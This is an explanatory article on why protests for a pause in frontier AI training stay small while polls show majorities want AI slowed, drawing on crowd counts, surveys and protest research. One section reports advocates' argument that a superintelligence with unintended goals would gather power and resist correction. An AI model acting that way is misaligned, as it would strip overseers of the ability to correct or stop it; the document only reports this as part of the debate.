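# Why protests for an AI pause stay small while most people want AI slowed

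## How big the protests are and what the polls say

An AI pause is a proposed halt to training AI systems more capable than today's, usually until their makers can show that they are safe. Campaign groups have held street protests for a pause since 2023, mostly outside the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. Over the same years, pollsters in the United States and Britain have found majorities who think AI is developing too quickly or who want firm limits on it. But the protests have stayed small, drawing dozens of people until 2025 and, by the best-supported counts, up to a few hundred in 2026.

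Whether the gap between the protests and the polls is puzzling depends on how many people march and whether those who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast want what the marchers want.

### What a pause would stop

Stop the AI Race, the group behind the San Francisco marches, wants an international agreement, including China, under which companies would stop training larger and more capable models but the public could keep using existing ones. Training is the stage at which a developer sets a model's internal parameters by running enormous quantities of data through specialized chips. Hindustan Times reports the proposal in *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, and adds that the group wants researchers who now work on raising capabilities to move to narrower applications and to alignment, the work of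 getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

No AI company wants to pause alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. No laboratory paused because, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, none could be confident that the others would follow.

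Campaigners have since tended to ask for a conditional pause, in which a company or country promises to stop if its rivals credibly stop too. For a London march in February 2026, the organizers demanded that the heads of AI companies support "a pause in principle". According to the event page, PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, this means a chief executive would back a pause if every other player stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that each company and country was honoring a treaty. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, as Lawfare quotes them, are similar. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

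Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, describes the longer-term aim in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). An international AI Safety Agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems, and any large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman one. Miller thinks governments could enforce this because a few firms dominate the supply of AI chips. He leaves the treaty drafting to other organizations.

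The main reason advocates give for a pause is the risk of losing control of AI. They argue that the leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking, and that nobody yet knows a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend. They say a system with other goals, and more ability than the people trying to correct it, would tend to gather power and resist correction, because both are useful for almost any goal. People might then be unable to stop it, and in the worst case it would kill everyone. Since nobody could repair that mistake afterwards, they conclude that companies should stop before training such a system.

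Chris, a 33-year-old who marched in London in November 2026, told a reporter that a superintelligence that does not share human values could extinguish human life in its pursuit of power. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak published his remarks, in which he twice acknowledged that this sounds like science fiction. PauseAI (2026), in its press release for the February march, quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. That range is Russell's reading of expert opinion, and many researchers would put the risk far lower. The demand for a pause does not depend on that estimate. In the same release, Miller argues that companies that do not know how to make a technology safe should stop until they do.

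### Who marches

Four groups come up again and again.

PauseAI began in 2023 and says it is active in more than 14 countries. It wants a global pause on frontier development until researchers know how to build powerful AI safely. Its American branch runs independently of the others.

Michaël Trazzi created Stop the AI Race. He is a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. The group's website has listed a single demand, which Financial Express (2026) reproduces: the head of every major laboratory must publicly commit to pausing if every other major laboratory "credibly does the same". Stop the AI Race (2026) noted on its page for a summer march that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2026 that he was open to the idea. By November the group had turned from companies to governments, and its marchers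 wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, according to an Agence France-Presse report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

Stop AI, a smaller San Francisco group, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

Pull the Plug is a British group founded at the end of 2025 by Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. It calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies on how companies should develop AI, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* The group focuses on harms that AI products already cause people, so a pause is not its central demand, although it marched with PauseAI in February.

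The crowds are more mixed than the list of organizers suggests. In London, Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators angry about the copying of their work and people worried about data centers' water use. Another protester, Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic but had come because of the speed of progress. *San Francisco*, an article on the German site rf-news, describes a similar mix at the July 2026 march in that city. The marchers included many people who feared for local jobs as well as firm opponents of superintelligence, and the sponsors included QuitGPT and Evitable as well as PauseAI and Stop AI.

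### Turnout since 2023

The early protests were small and scattered. PauseAI lists fourteen in 2023, two of which it marks as not officially its own. They began with four days outside Google DeepMind in London in May and ended on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was hosting an international summit on AI safety. An attendee at one of the protests on 21 October commented under *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that they already knew about 80% of the participants. Gordon (2024) reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* that campaigners had protested in thirteen countries by May 2024.

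The marches of 2026 were bigger, and journalists covered them more closely. Stop the AI Race has held four in San Francisco since March. Campbell (2026) covered the March one for local television in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. The September march fell on a Thursday during Dreamforce, a technology conference that brought about 43,000 people to the city. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reports that the march ended at City Hall, where protesters asked the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency. Torrez (2026) covered it for another local station in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

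When Anthropic went public on 19 November, protesters gathered on both coasts. In San Francisco, they gathered outside the company's headquarters (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI*, 2026). In New York, where executives rang the Nasdaq opening bell, some demonstrators tried to block the front door (Wilkins, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, 2026).

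| Date | Place | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2023 | One site of an international protest | 30 to 40 | An attendee, under *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* |
| Up to about spring 2025 | Britain | Under 50 at the largest | Miller, an organizer |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak | Transformer, counter not named |
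| 28 February 2026 | London | 500 over the day, assembly included | Pull the Plug, an organizer, in Transformer |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organizer, in Financial Express |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | "Dozens" | Campbell |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | About 350 | rf-news |
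| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | About 400 | Financial Express, counter not named |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | AFP, in La Nación |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris | About 100 | Pause IA, an organizer, in La Nación |
| 19 November 2026 | San Francisco | More than 100 | EconoTimes |
| 19 November 2026 | New York | No count; at least four arrests | Wilkins |
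| Late November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" | Anadolu Agency, in Yeni Şafak |

The three rows for 11 July describe the same crowd on the same afternoon, but the highest figure is about twice the lowest, so readers who relied on a single outlet could have different ideas of the march's size. "Over 200" is a minimum, so the reports do not strictly contradict one another. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), a local picture report, gives only "hundreds".

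These counts differ partly because a crowd at its peak is smaller than the total number of people who attend during the day, so 300 and 500 can both be right for the February march in London. They also depend on who is counting. Trazzi announced nearly 200 people in March and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, while the local broadcaster reported dozens. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer who took part, puts the February march in London at "thousands", a figure neither organizing group claimed.

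A margin of error of a factor of two either way seems about right for these crowd figures. San Francisco's marches drew nearly 200 people in March and about 150 in November, a difference too small to show whether they grew or shrank. The growth from 30 or 40 people in 2023 to 300 in 2026 is too large to be a counting error.

Miller estimates that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled "approximately every 7 months", though he calls the fit very rough. A commenter under his post objected that the February march combined two organizations' supporters. Miller says PauseAI and Pull the Plug came in equal numbers, so by the commenter's reasoning only about 150 of the 300 marchers were there for a pause, and the comparable figures over two and a half years were about 20, 20, 40 and 150. Those figures still show growth, but four points with a jump at the end are weak evidence that it was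 exponential. If attendance kept growing at Miller's rate from 300 in February, a little over 700 people would march in London by late November. "Hundreds" is consistent with that number, but also with no growth.

Turnout in San Francisco has not risen or fallen steadily. The September march was the smallest of the four, even though it came amid renewed argument over AI safety after OpenAI disclosed several cases of worrying behavior by its models. It was held on a weekday morning, which probably reduced turnout. In November, organizers called rallies in about twenty cities at once, and AFP gives figures for only two of them, so the worldwide total that day may well have exceeded any single march. In remarks carried by the Greek site Enikos, Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the San Francisco rally, told AFP that outsiders might hear the movement as a whisper, but that enough people whispering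 together make a lot of noise.

These crowds should not all be counted together. The New York protest on 19 November brought together climate, socialist and community groups, including Sunrise NYC and the city's Democratic Socialists of America (Hendrix, 2026, *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*). Some protesters carried signs reading "Freeze AI", but the organizers' press release was about the danger to ordinary people's retirement savings if AI shares collapse. Counting everyone there as marching for a pause would overstate the pause campaign's turnout.

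The February march in London and the July march in San Francisco appear to be the largest in the table, though the November march in London may have been larger if "hundreds" meant 600 or 700 people. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* announces another march through central London on 5 December 2026, open to any group with concerns about AI, with pay-what-you-can buses for people from elsewhere.

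### What the polls ask

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so the overall majority is clear. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said the pace was too fast. Eight in ten adults also wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. That question is closer to the marchers' central fear than the one about speed, although few people would probably say they opposed the idea.

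None of this amounts to support for a pause. CBS News and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,051 adults about AI between 16 and 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Yet *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely, and that the most common preference was to slow it down. Most also said that the United States needs to develop AI to stay competitive, and must do so faster than China.

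A pause falls between slowing AI and stopping it. Someone who opposes stopping AI might accept a pause, because it is temporary and would leave today's chatbots running. But someone who only wants slower development might reject it, because it would halt the training that makes the systems more capable. Worry about China is a strong argument against a pause by American companies alone but a much weaker one against a pause that binds both countries, which is why the marchers insist that it cover both. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the November rally, told AFP that China would gain the lead if only the United States slowed down.

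*Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), an activists' newsletter, reports a British poll that the campaign group Control AI and YouGov published in October 2023. In it, 60% endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities. Such a ban is very nearly the treaty that Stop the AI Race now wants, and the poll shows that the sentiment is not limited to Americans. The results deserve some discount because they are three years old and Control AI was campaigning in London for limits on AI in the same weeks. The percentages also don't show how much the answers depend on the wording of the question or how much respondents care about the issue.

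Turnout is small relative to support even if the polls greatly overstate that support. The San Francisco Bay Area has roughly six million adults. If they think as the country does, nearly four million of them believe AI is developing too quickly. The highest count for the July march was 400 people, or about one in ten thousand of that group. If only a tenth of the four million would support a halt to training, which is well below the British figure for an outright ban, the march drew one in a thousand of the people who agreed with it. That assumes every marcher wanted a pause, though some had plainly come about their jobs or their rent.

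Sympathizers (people who share a campaign's goal, whether or not they act on it) far outnumber marchers in any cause, but the size of the gap is puzzling here. On a cautious reading of the polls, hundreds of thousands of people around San Francisco, and very likely as many around London, would support something close to what the marchers demand. After more than three years of protests, the largest crowds in either city number in the hundreds. Transformer's reporter thought the February march was a promising start but still called it tiny beside the protests London has seen for other causes.

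## How sympathizers become protesters, and where most drop out

A well-known study measured how many sympathizers stay away from a march. In 1983, the Dutch peace movement held a mass demonstration against a plan to station cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Bert Klandermans, a Dutch social psychologist, and his colleague Dirk Oegema surveyed a sample of the population. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements, reports that 74% of respondents opposed the missiles and 4% went to the demonstration, so seventeen or eighteen opponents stayed home for each one who marched.

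By ordinary standards, this was a major success. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, writes that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of a population. He cites surveys from 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, in which a steady 6 to 7% of people said they had joined a lawful demonstration, for any cause, in the past year. The Dutch peace movement got more than half that share onto the streets for one event, though about 95% of the people who agreed with it did not take part.

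To judge whether the much larger shortfall in the AI protests needs a special explanation, it helps to know where people drop out.

### The four steps

Klandermans and Oegema described protest mobilization as a funnel with four steps. A person has to sympathize with the cause, hear about the event, want to take part, and be able to (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, *The social psychology of protest*, 2013).

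Klandermans distinguishes consensus mobilization, which is winning people over, from action mobilization, which is getting convinced people to act. A campaign can do well at one and badly at the other. Polls on AI measure only how many people agree, and much of that agreement may have formed without the pause groups, since people can come to distrust AI through their jobs, their children's homework or the news. If so, the pause campaign has a very large number of sympathizers who have never had any contact with it.

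The Dutch sympathizers who marched had usually had some contact with the peace movement. They also thought the demonstration would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race, even if they did not believe it would stop the missiles. They knew other people who intended to go, and nothing such as illness or work kept them away on the day.

Oegema and Klandermans later studied a petition against the same missiles and published their results in 1994. Of the people who at first intended to sign, 18.2% had changed their minds several months later, and 14.8% of the rest never signed. The campaign therefore lost about 30% of its willing signers (1 − 0.818 × 0.852 ≈ 0.30). The people who changed their minds tended to be weakly committed and to have little support from those around them. Those who kept their intention but did not sign tended to lack contact with others who had signed.

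Signing a petition takes a minute and can usually wait until the next day, but a march takes an afternoon on a fixed date, so it probably loses more of its willing supporters. Other obligations matter more as the action becomes more demanding. Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, was far more demanding than a Saturday march in central London. The sociologist Doug McAdam found that 22% of its volunteers had full-time jobs, and most of those were teachers with the summer off. Only 2% were parents.

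### Why a sympathizer might let others march

Even people with a free afternoon may have a sensible reason to stay home. Some benefits, such as clean air or a law against discrimination, go to everyone once anybody has won them, including people who did nothing to win them. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson concluded that rational people would therefore leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. They would take part only if participants got something that others did not, or if those who stayed away faced a penalty. He called these selective incentives.

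Campaigning for a pause in AI training is an unusually pure case of the free-rider problem. If a pause prevented a catastrophe, it would save people who had never heard of the campaign as well as those who had marched for it. One extra marcher would also make almost no difference to whether governments agreed to a pause.

The reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let p be the amount by which one more marcher raises the chance of success, B the value of success to that person, and C the cost of going. On Olson's account, the person goes only if

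p × B > C

If, for illustration, one more marcher raises the chance of averting human extinction by one in a billion, marching is probably not worth the bus fare to someone who counts only their own life, but to someone who counts all eight billion lives, it saves eight on average. The free-rider problem is therefore severe for people who are mildly worried about their own future, but it almost disappears for people who care a great deal about strangers and accept the argument for extinction risk. Pause campaigns would then attract a small number of very committed people and few others, which is roughly how the early protests looked.

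Olson's theory has well-known problems, though. Klandermans points out that it explains why people do not take part but does poorly at explaining why anyone does. The sociologist Pamela Oliver argued in 1980 that selective incentives run into the same problem, because somebody has to pay for the T-shirts and train tickets, and everyone would prefer that somebody else did. *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action* (Finkel and Muller, 1998), which surveyed the same West Germans over time, found that money and social pressure had little influence on whether people protested. People were influenced by how much they wanted the shared benefit and how important they thought taking part was.

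People also march for reasons the inequality leaves out. Klandermans lists acting as a member of a group and expressing one's views, and argues that anger strengthens every motive. An illustrator who marches because AI companies have copied her work may not be estimating her effect on policy.

Klandermans argues that people are usually more likely to join a march when they expect a large crowd, even though a large crowd would let them leave the job to others. A small march is unlikely to impress anyone, so people who expect one see little point in going, and by staying home they keep it small. A campaign whose marches have drawn a few hundred people could therefore fail to draw sympathizers who would happily join a crowd of fifty thousand.

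The best test of how much free riding matters may be to ask non-participants why they didn't take part. Edward Walsh and Rex Warland did this after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when more than 150,000 people temporarily evacuated. Residents formed an organization to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the cleanup, but only 13% of those who agreed with these goals took part in its activities. The following table takes the reasons the other 87% gave, as listed in *Micromobilization*, and sorts them by the steps of the funnel.

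| Where they dropped out | Reasons they gave | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reached them | Unaware of the organization (26%), never invited (8%) | 34% |
| They did not want to take part | Opposed to joining any group (9%), disagreed with the tactics (6%), felt powerless (5%), thought others could do it (5%), denied that the problem was serious (4%), social pressure (2%), found the issue too technical (2%) | 33% |
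| Something prevented them | Family and personal preoccupations (18%), economic pressures (7%) | 25% |
| Other | | 8% |

In the textbook account, all of these people are free riders, but only 5% gave Olson's reason, that others could do the job without them. Some of the rest may have had the same reason but given the interviewer a more polite one, such as "family preoccupations." Still, a quarter of them could not have been free riding, because they did not know that the organization existed, although it was working on a nuclear accident in their own neighborhood.

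### Being asked

Many studies of who protests emphasize whether somebody invited them. The political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady argued in 1995 that people take part in politics because they want to, because they can, and because someone asks them (summarized in Walgrave and Verhulst's *Lonely in the masses*, 2007).

*Process and Protest* (Schussman and Soule, 2005) uses Verba, Schlozman and Brady's survey of Americans to compare three explanations for why some people protest. Protesters may have fewer competing obligations, be more engaged in politics, or be in a better position for others to recruit them. In a logistic regression that held the other factors constant, being asked to protest was the strongest predictor of protesting.

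Who does the asking also matters. According to *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014), mobilization spreads through networks of acquaintances, and an invitation from someone you know is a key reason for going. In the Dutch study, friends, relatives and neighbors had more influence on who intended to march than formal links, such as hearing from a peace organization. *Micromobilization* also reports interviews with 34 women who had joined a movement. Friends, partners or relatives had brought in 26 of them, and the other eight had become involved on their own initiative. Many of the women said they had joined because their beliefs had changed, but for most of them the change came after they had met other members. So people do not always pass through the funnel in order, and sometimes they agree with the cause only after a friend has invited them.

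Researchers disagree about why a friend's request works so well. *Micromobilization* stresses the rewards and penalties of friendship, such as a friend's disapproval if you don't show up. That is hard to reconcile with Finkel and Muller's finding that social pressure had little effect on protest in West Germany. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans suggest that people in a network are more likely to hear about an event, that those around them hold them to their promises, and that talking about politics together turns private complaints into shared ones. If hearing about the event is what matters, a good mailing list could replace many personal requests, but if promises matter more, organizers need people who will ring their friends on the morning of the march.

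The evidence that asking people gets them to protest also has several weaknesses. Organizers tend to start recruiting among people they know, as Klandermans notes, and those people are more likely than strangers to say yes. The people who get asked would therefore protest more often even if the invitation had no effect. Surveys usually rely on people's memory of whether someone asked them, and those who went to a protest have more reason to remember. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans warn that most findings in their field are correlations, which don't show whether belonging to organizations makes people feel effective or feeling effective leads people to join. Strong conviction can also apparently take the place of an invitation. The sociologist Kristin Luker found that others had recruited most of the American pro-choice activists she studied, while the pro-life activists were more likely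 to have sought out the movement themselves.

The limited evidence on how AI protests recruit fits the idea that they started among friends, since one attendee in 2023 already knew most of the crowd. Asking acquaintances is an effective way to fill a small protest, but organizers soon run out of acquaintances to ask. By February 2026 the London organizers were also reaching people who don't keep up with AI news. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon filled the headlines that week, and Transformer's reporter expected everyone to bring it up, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it. Some still came with people they knew, including the three picture-book authors and illustrators who arrived together.

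### The arithmetic of the London march

The funnel can be written as a product:

turnout = people within reach × share who sympathize × share of sympathizers asked × share of those asked who are willing × share of the willing who go

Each share is a fraction of the people left after the previous step, so the formula is true by definition. It is useful because it shows how few people have to pass each step to produce a given crowd. "Asked" here means reached by any request to march, whether from a friend or a poster.

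In the Netherlands, 74% sympathized and 4% marched. So about one sympathizer in eighteen heard about the march, wanted to go and went.

Greater London has about seven million adults. If Londoners share the 60% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI in the 2023 British poll, the city has about 4.2 million sympathizers. At the Dutch rate, about 227,000 of them would have marched in February 2026, instead of about 300.

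Even if only 10% of Londoners supported a ban, about 38,000 would march at the Dutch rate. Support would have to be below 0.1% to produce a march of 300, and no poll has found a share close to that low. Uncertainty about the size and makeup of the crowd changes the result by a factor of about two, while the gap between 300 and 227,000 is a factor of more than 700.

Another possibility is that Londoners were as willing to march as the Dutch, but far fewer of them were asked. If the Dutch campaign reached all of its sympathizers, 5.4% of the people it asked marched, and if it reached fewer, the rate was higher. At 5.4%, getting 300 marchers would require asking about 5,500 sympathizers (300 ÷ 0.054), or 0.13% of London's 4.2 million. If the Dutch campaign reached only half of its sympathizers, the rate was twice as high, and London's organizers would have needed to ask only about 2,800. The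 number of people asked depends only on the size of the crowd and the turnout rate among those asked, not on London's population or the poll.

A figure of 5,500 is believable for two small groups, one of which was only a few months old. It may seem to show that the organizers simply asked too few people. But nobody has to assume Dutch levels of willingness, and with lower ones the same crowd is consistent with a much wider appeal:

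| Share of London's sympathizers asked | People asked | Share of them who marched, if 300 came |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 5,500 | 1 in 18 |
| 1% | 42,000 | 1 in 140 |
| 10% | 420,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 100% | 4.2 million | 1 in 14,000 |

Turnout alone doesn't show which row is right. A campaign that fits the first row mainly needs to invite more people, while one that fits the third has already reached a huge audience that wasn't interested. The real campaign probably fit several rows at once, because a friend's invitation and a poster have very different success rates. A few hundred personal requests could have produced most of the crowd while hundreds of thousands of people scrolled past an advertisement.

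The Dutch rate is also a demanding benchmark, since very few campaigns get 4% of a country to a demonstration and many majority opinions produce no demonstrations at all. Ordinary protest activity is a fairer comparison. If Londoners demonstrate as often as other Europeans did in the surveys Klandermans cites, roughly 450,000 of them join a lawful march in a typical year. The February crowd was less than one 1,500th of that number. London has plenty of people who will march for something, though most of them may care more about other causes or never have heard of this one.

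The calculation makes it unlikely that practical obstacles kept the crowd small. The London march took place on a Saturday in the middle of the city. Even if obstacles had stopped nine out of ten people who wanted to go, there would have been only 3,000 willing people in a city of seven million adults. Nearly all of the loss would have happened earlier, among people whom nobody asked or who did not want to come.

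Campaigns can measure these losses more directly than outsiders can. *Open Closed Mobilization patterns* (Walgrave and Klandermans, 2010) describes three jobs for organizers: telling people about the event, persuading them that it is worth attending, and helping the willing get there. A group that records how many people it invites, how many promise to come and how many arrive can see which of these jobs is going badly. Counting supporters is less informative, because many people who support a cause in other ways don't demonstrate. In the same European surveys, about 25% of people had signed a petition in the past year, roughly four times as many as had demonstrated. The tens of thousands of signatures on the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter are therefore a poor guide to how many people would march, particularly as the signers did not all live in one city.

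Better recruitment and logistics would also affect turnout differently. The pay-what-you-can buses for the December march will help people outside London who already want to come. If the buses doubled the share of willing people who get to the march, a crowd of 300 would become 600.

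## The view that many people worry but few care enough

According to this view, protests for an AI pause stay small because most people who want AI slowed care more about other issues. Providing buses only helps people who already want to march, and perhaps very few do. Most Americans who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast probably mean it, but they also think that groceries and health care cost too much and that Washington is corrupt, and most of them rank AI well below those concerns. Political scientists call the importance a person gives an issue, compared with other issues, its salience, which is separate from the side the person takes. On this view, people give up their free time to protest only for the few issues that matter most to them, so the pause campaign can't draw large crowds even though most people agree that AI is moving too fast.

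Polls on AI can hide how few people care strongly about it, because they get people to think for a few minutes about something they might otherwise ignore for weeks. In 2026, more than 60% of Republicans and of Democrats told Ipsos that AI development should slow down, and communities across the country have resisted new data centers. But when Ipsos simply asks people what is on their minds, neither AI nor data centers has so far been among the leading answers, according to Alec Tyson of Ipsos, whose remarks appear in techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026).

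The feelings people report are also fairly mild. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to choose every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". A cautious person may well want AI companies to slow down, but caution is a weaker reason than anger to protest outside their offices.

### What a yes is worth

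Almost half of American adults have told pollsters they support a ban on factory farming, but most of them still buy its products. One critic of the AI polls compared them to this finding in an online debate among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. The critic argued that people will agree with an idea when asked, but far fewer actively support a specific policy.

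A survey researcher replied that a ban on factory farming would make most respondents change what they eat, while a pause on AI would require no obvious sacrifice. Many people also think they ought to disapprove of factory farming, so some may say they support a ban because that sounds like the decent answer. The researcher's team had looked briefly for the same effect in answers about AI and found no sign of it in either direction. The team had also rerun the factory farming poll and found support close to 15%. The researcher concluded that some questions produce misleadingly high support, but that this doesn't justify dismissing every majority.

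The reply makes support for a pause more believable, but the 15% figure suggests that little would change if the reply were wrong. Even if polls on AI limits were as inflated as the farming poll, by a factor of about three, British support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI would still be about 20%. That is far too high to explain why a London march drew only 300 people. If the view is right, people must support limits on AI but give the issue very little weight.

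Supporting a pause requires little sacrifice, which also helps explain how many people could worry about AI without caring enough to protest. A pause might have large downsides, such as slower progress in medicine, but few people would notice them right away. Someone who wants to ban factory farms has to decide what to do about it at every meal, while a person can support an AI pause for years without ever having to act on that opinion.

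### How the question moves the answer

Some survey respondents will agree with almost any statement, because agreeing is polite and takes little thought. Researchers call this acquiescence. Because of it, a poll that asks people whether they agree that companies should pause AI will probably find more support than one that asks them to choose between pausing and carrying on. People can also agree with two statements that are in tension, as the CBS News poll suggests, since it found support for both slowing AI down and outpacing China.

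Wording had a modest effect on support for a pause in 2023, and a majority backed one under each wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. YouGov tried several framings the same year and found 58 to 61% in support and 19 to 23% against. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain its lower figure. Among people who took a side, 67% favored a pause in Rethink Priorities' estimate and 72 to 76% did in YouGov's polls. Regulation was more popular, with 70% saying the government should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines and 21% saying it should not.

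Those surveys are now three years old. A newer test, about data centers (the buildings full of chips in which companies train and run AI), found a much larger effect. For *Views of AI and data centers*, Navigator Research polled 1,000 registered voters in December 2025. It gave them an argument for building more data centers, which cited jobs, the economy and competition with China, and then one of two rebuttals. The rebuttal that accepted more building, as long as it protected consumers and the environment and tech companies paid their fair share, beat the argument for building by 44 points. The rebuttal that called for slowing or stopping construction beat it by only 4 points.

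The rebuttals differ in more than one way, so the 40-point difference isn't due only to the words "slow or stop". The second also claimed that data centers damage people's health and enrich tech billionaires, which some respondents may not have believed. Opposition to data centers was widespread by the November 2026 elections, so repeating the test might give a different result. Still, the second rebuttal is closer to a call for a pause, and it was tested against the arguments that opponents of a pause would use. Polls that ask only whether AI is moving too fast leave out those arguments and probably overstate how much support would survive a political fight.

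### Where AI ranks among the country's problems

Question format matters even more when pollsters ask people to compare issues. In April 2026, Pew Research Center had people rate thirteen national problems one at a time, while Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words. The table compares some results from Pew's *Appendix* (2026) with those in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

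| Problem | Rated it "a very big problem" (Pew) | Named it as most important (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of health care | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | Under 0.5% |
| Gun violence | 49% | Under 0.5% |
| Climate change | 39% | 1% |
| Illegal immigration | 38% | 11% |
| AI | Not on the list | 1% (all technology) |

The categories don't match exactly. Gallup's immigration figure covers all immigration, and its climate figure includes pollution. But the pattern is too large for these differences to explain. Nearly half of Americans call gun violence a very big problem, but almost none name it when they have to think of a problem themselves. High ratings are also a poor guide to which problems come to mind first. Climate change and illegal immigration have almost the same rating, but eleven times as many people name immigration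 as climate change.

Pew asked 5,103 adults to rate thirteen problems, and AI was not among them (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation*). Gallup has no separate category for AI either. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which presumably also includes complaints about phones and social media. This category stood at 1% in December 2025 and in April, August and September 2026, and below 0.5% in the months between (Gallup, 2026). These changes do not show a trend, since a move from 0.4% to 0.5% would be enough to change the rounded figure. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Respondents could give more than one answer, so AI did not have to come first to be counted.

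Lack of news doesn't explain the low figure. In a June 2026 survey of 1,033 registered voters, 48% said they had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs (Narrative Strategies, 2026). But much of what people hear is probably about new products, and someone can read about chatbots every day without coming across the idea that governments could stop companies from training more powerful ones.

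### What voters said in November 2026

After the midterm elections, pollsters published figures that seem to contradict each other. In one large voter poll, 23% called AI and data centers crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026), which draws on the network's exit polls, reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. But Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a webinar that AI came last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes in his firm's post-election poll (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

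Many people can worry about AI while few vote on it, mainly because a voter can call many issues crucial but has only one main reason for a vote. Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026), in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, report that more than half of the people in the AP Voter Poll called government corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same about the cost of living. Many voters must have had several crucial issues. Suppose the 23% of voters who called AI crucial each had five such issues and chose the main one at random. AI would then be the main issue for about 4.6% of voters. Cygnal's figure is lower, at 1%, which would mean that only about one in 23 of the voters who called AI crucial put it first.

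Buchanan and the 23% may also have been addressing different subjects. Buchanan spoke only of AI, while the 23% were asked about AI and data centers together, so someone worried mainly about their electricity bill could call the issue crucial without having a view on superintelligence. An issue can also matter to voters without changing how they vote. Most self-identified Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed having a new data center in their area, yet they voted mostly for Republican candidates, while most opponents of data centers overall backed Democrats.

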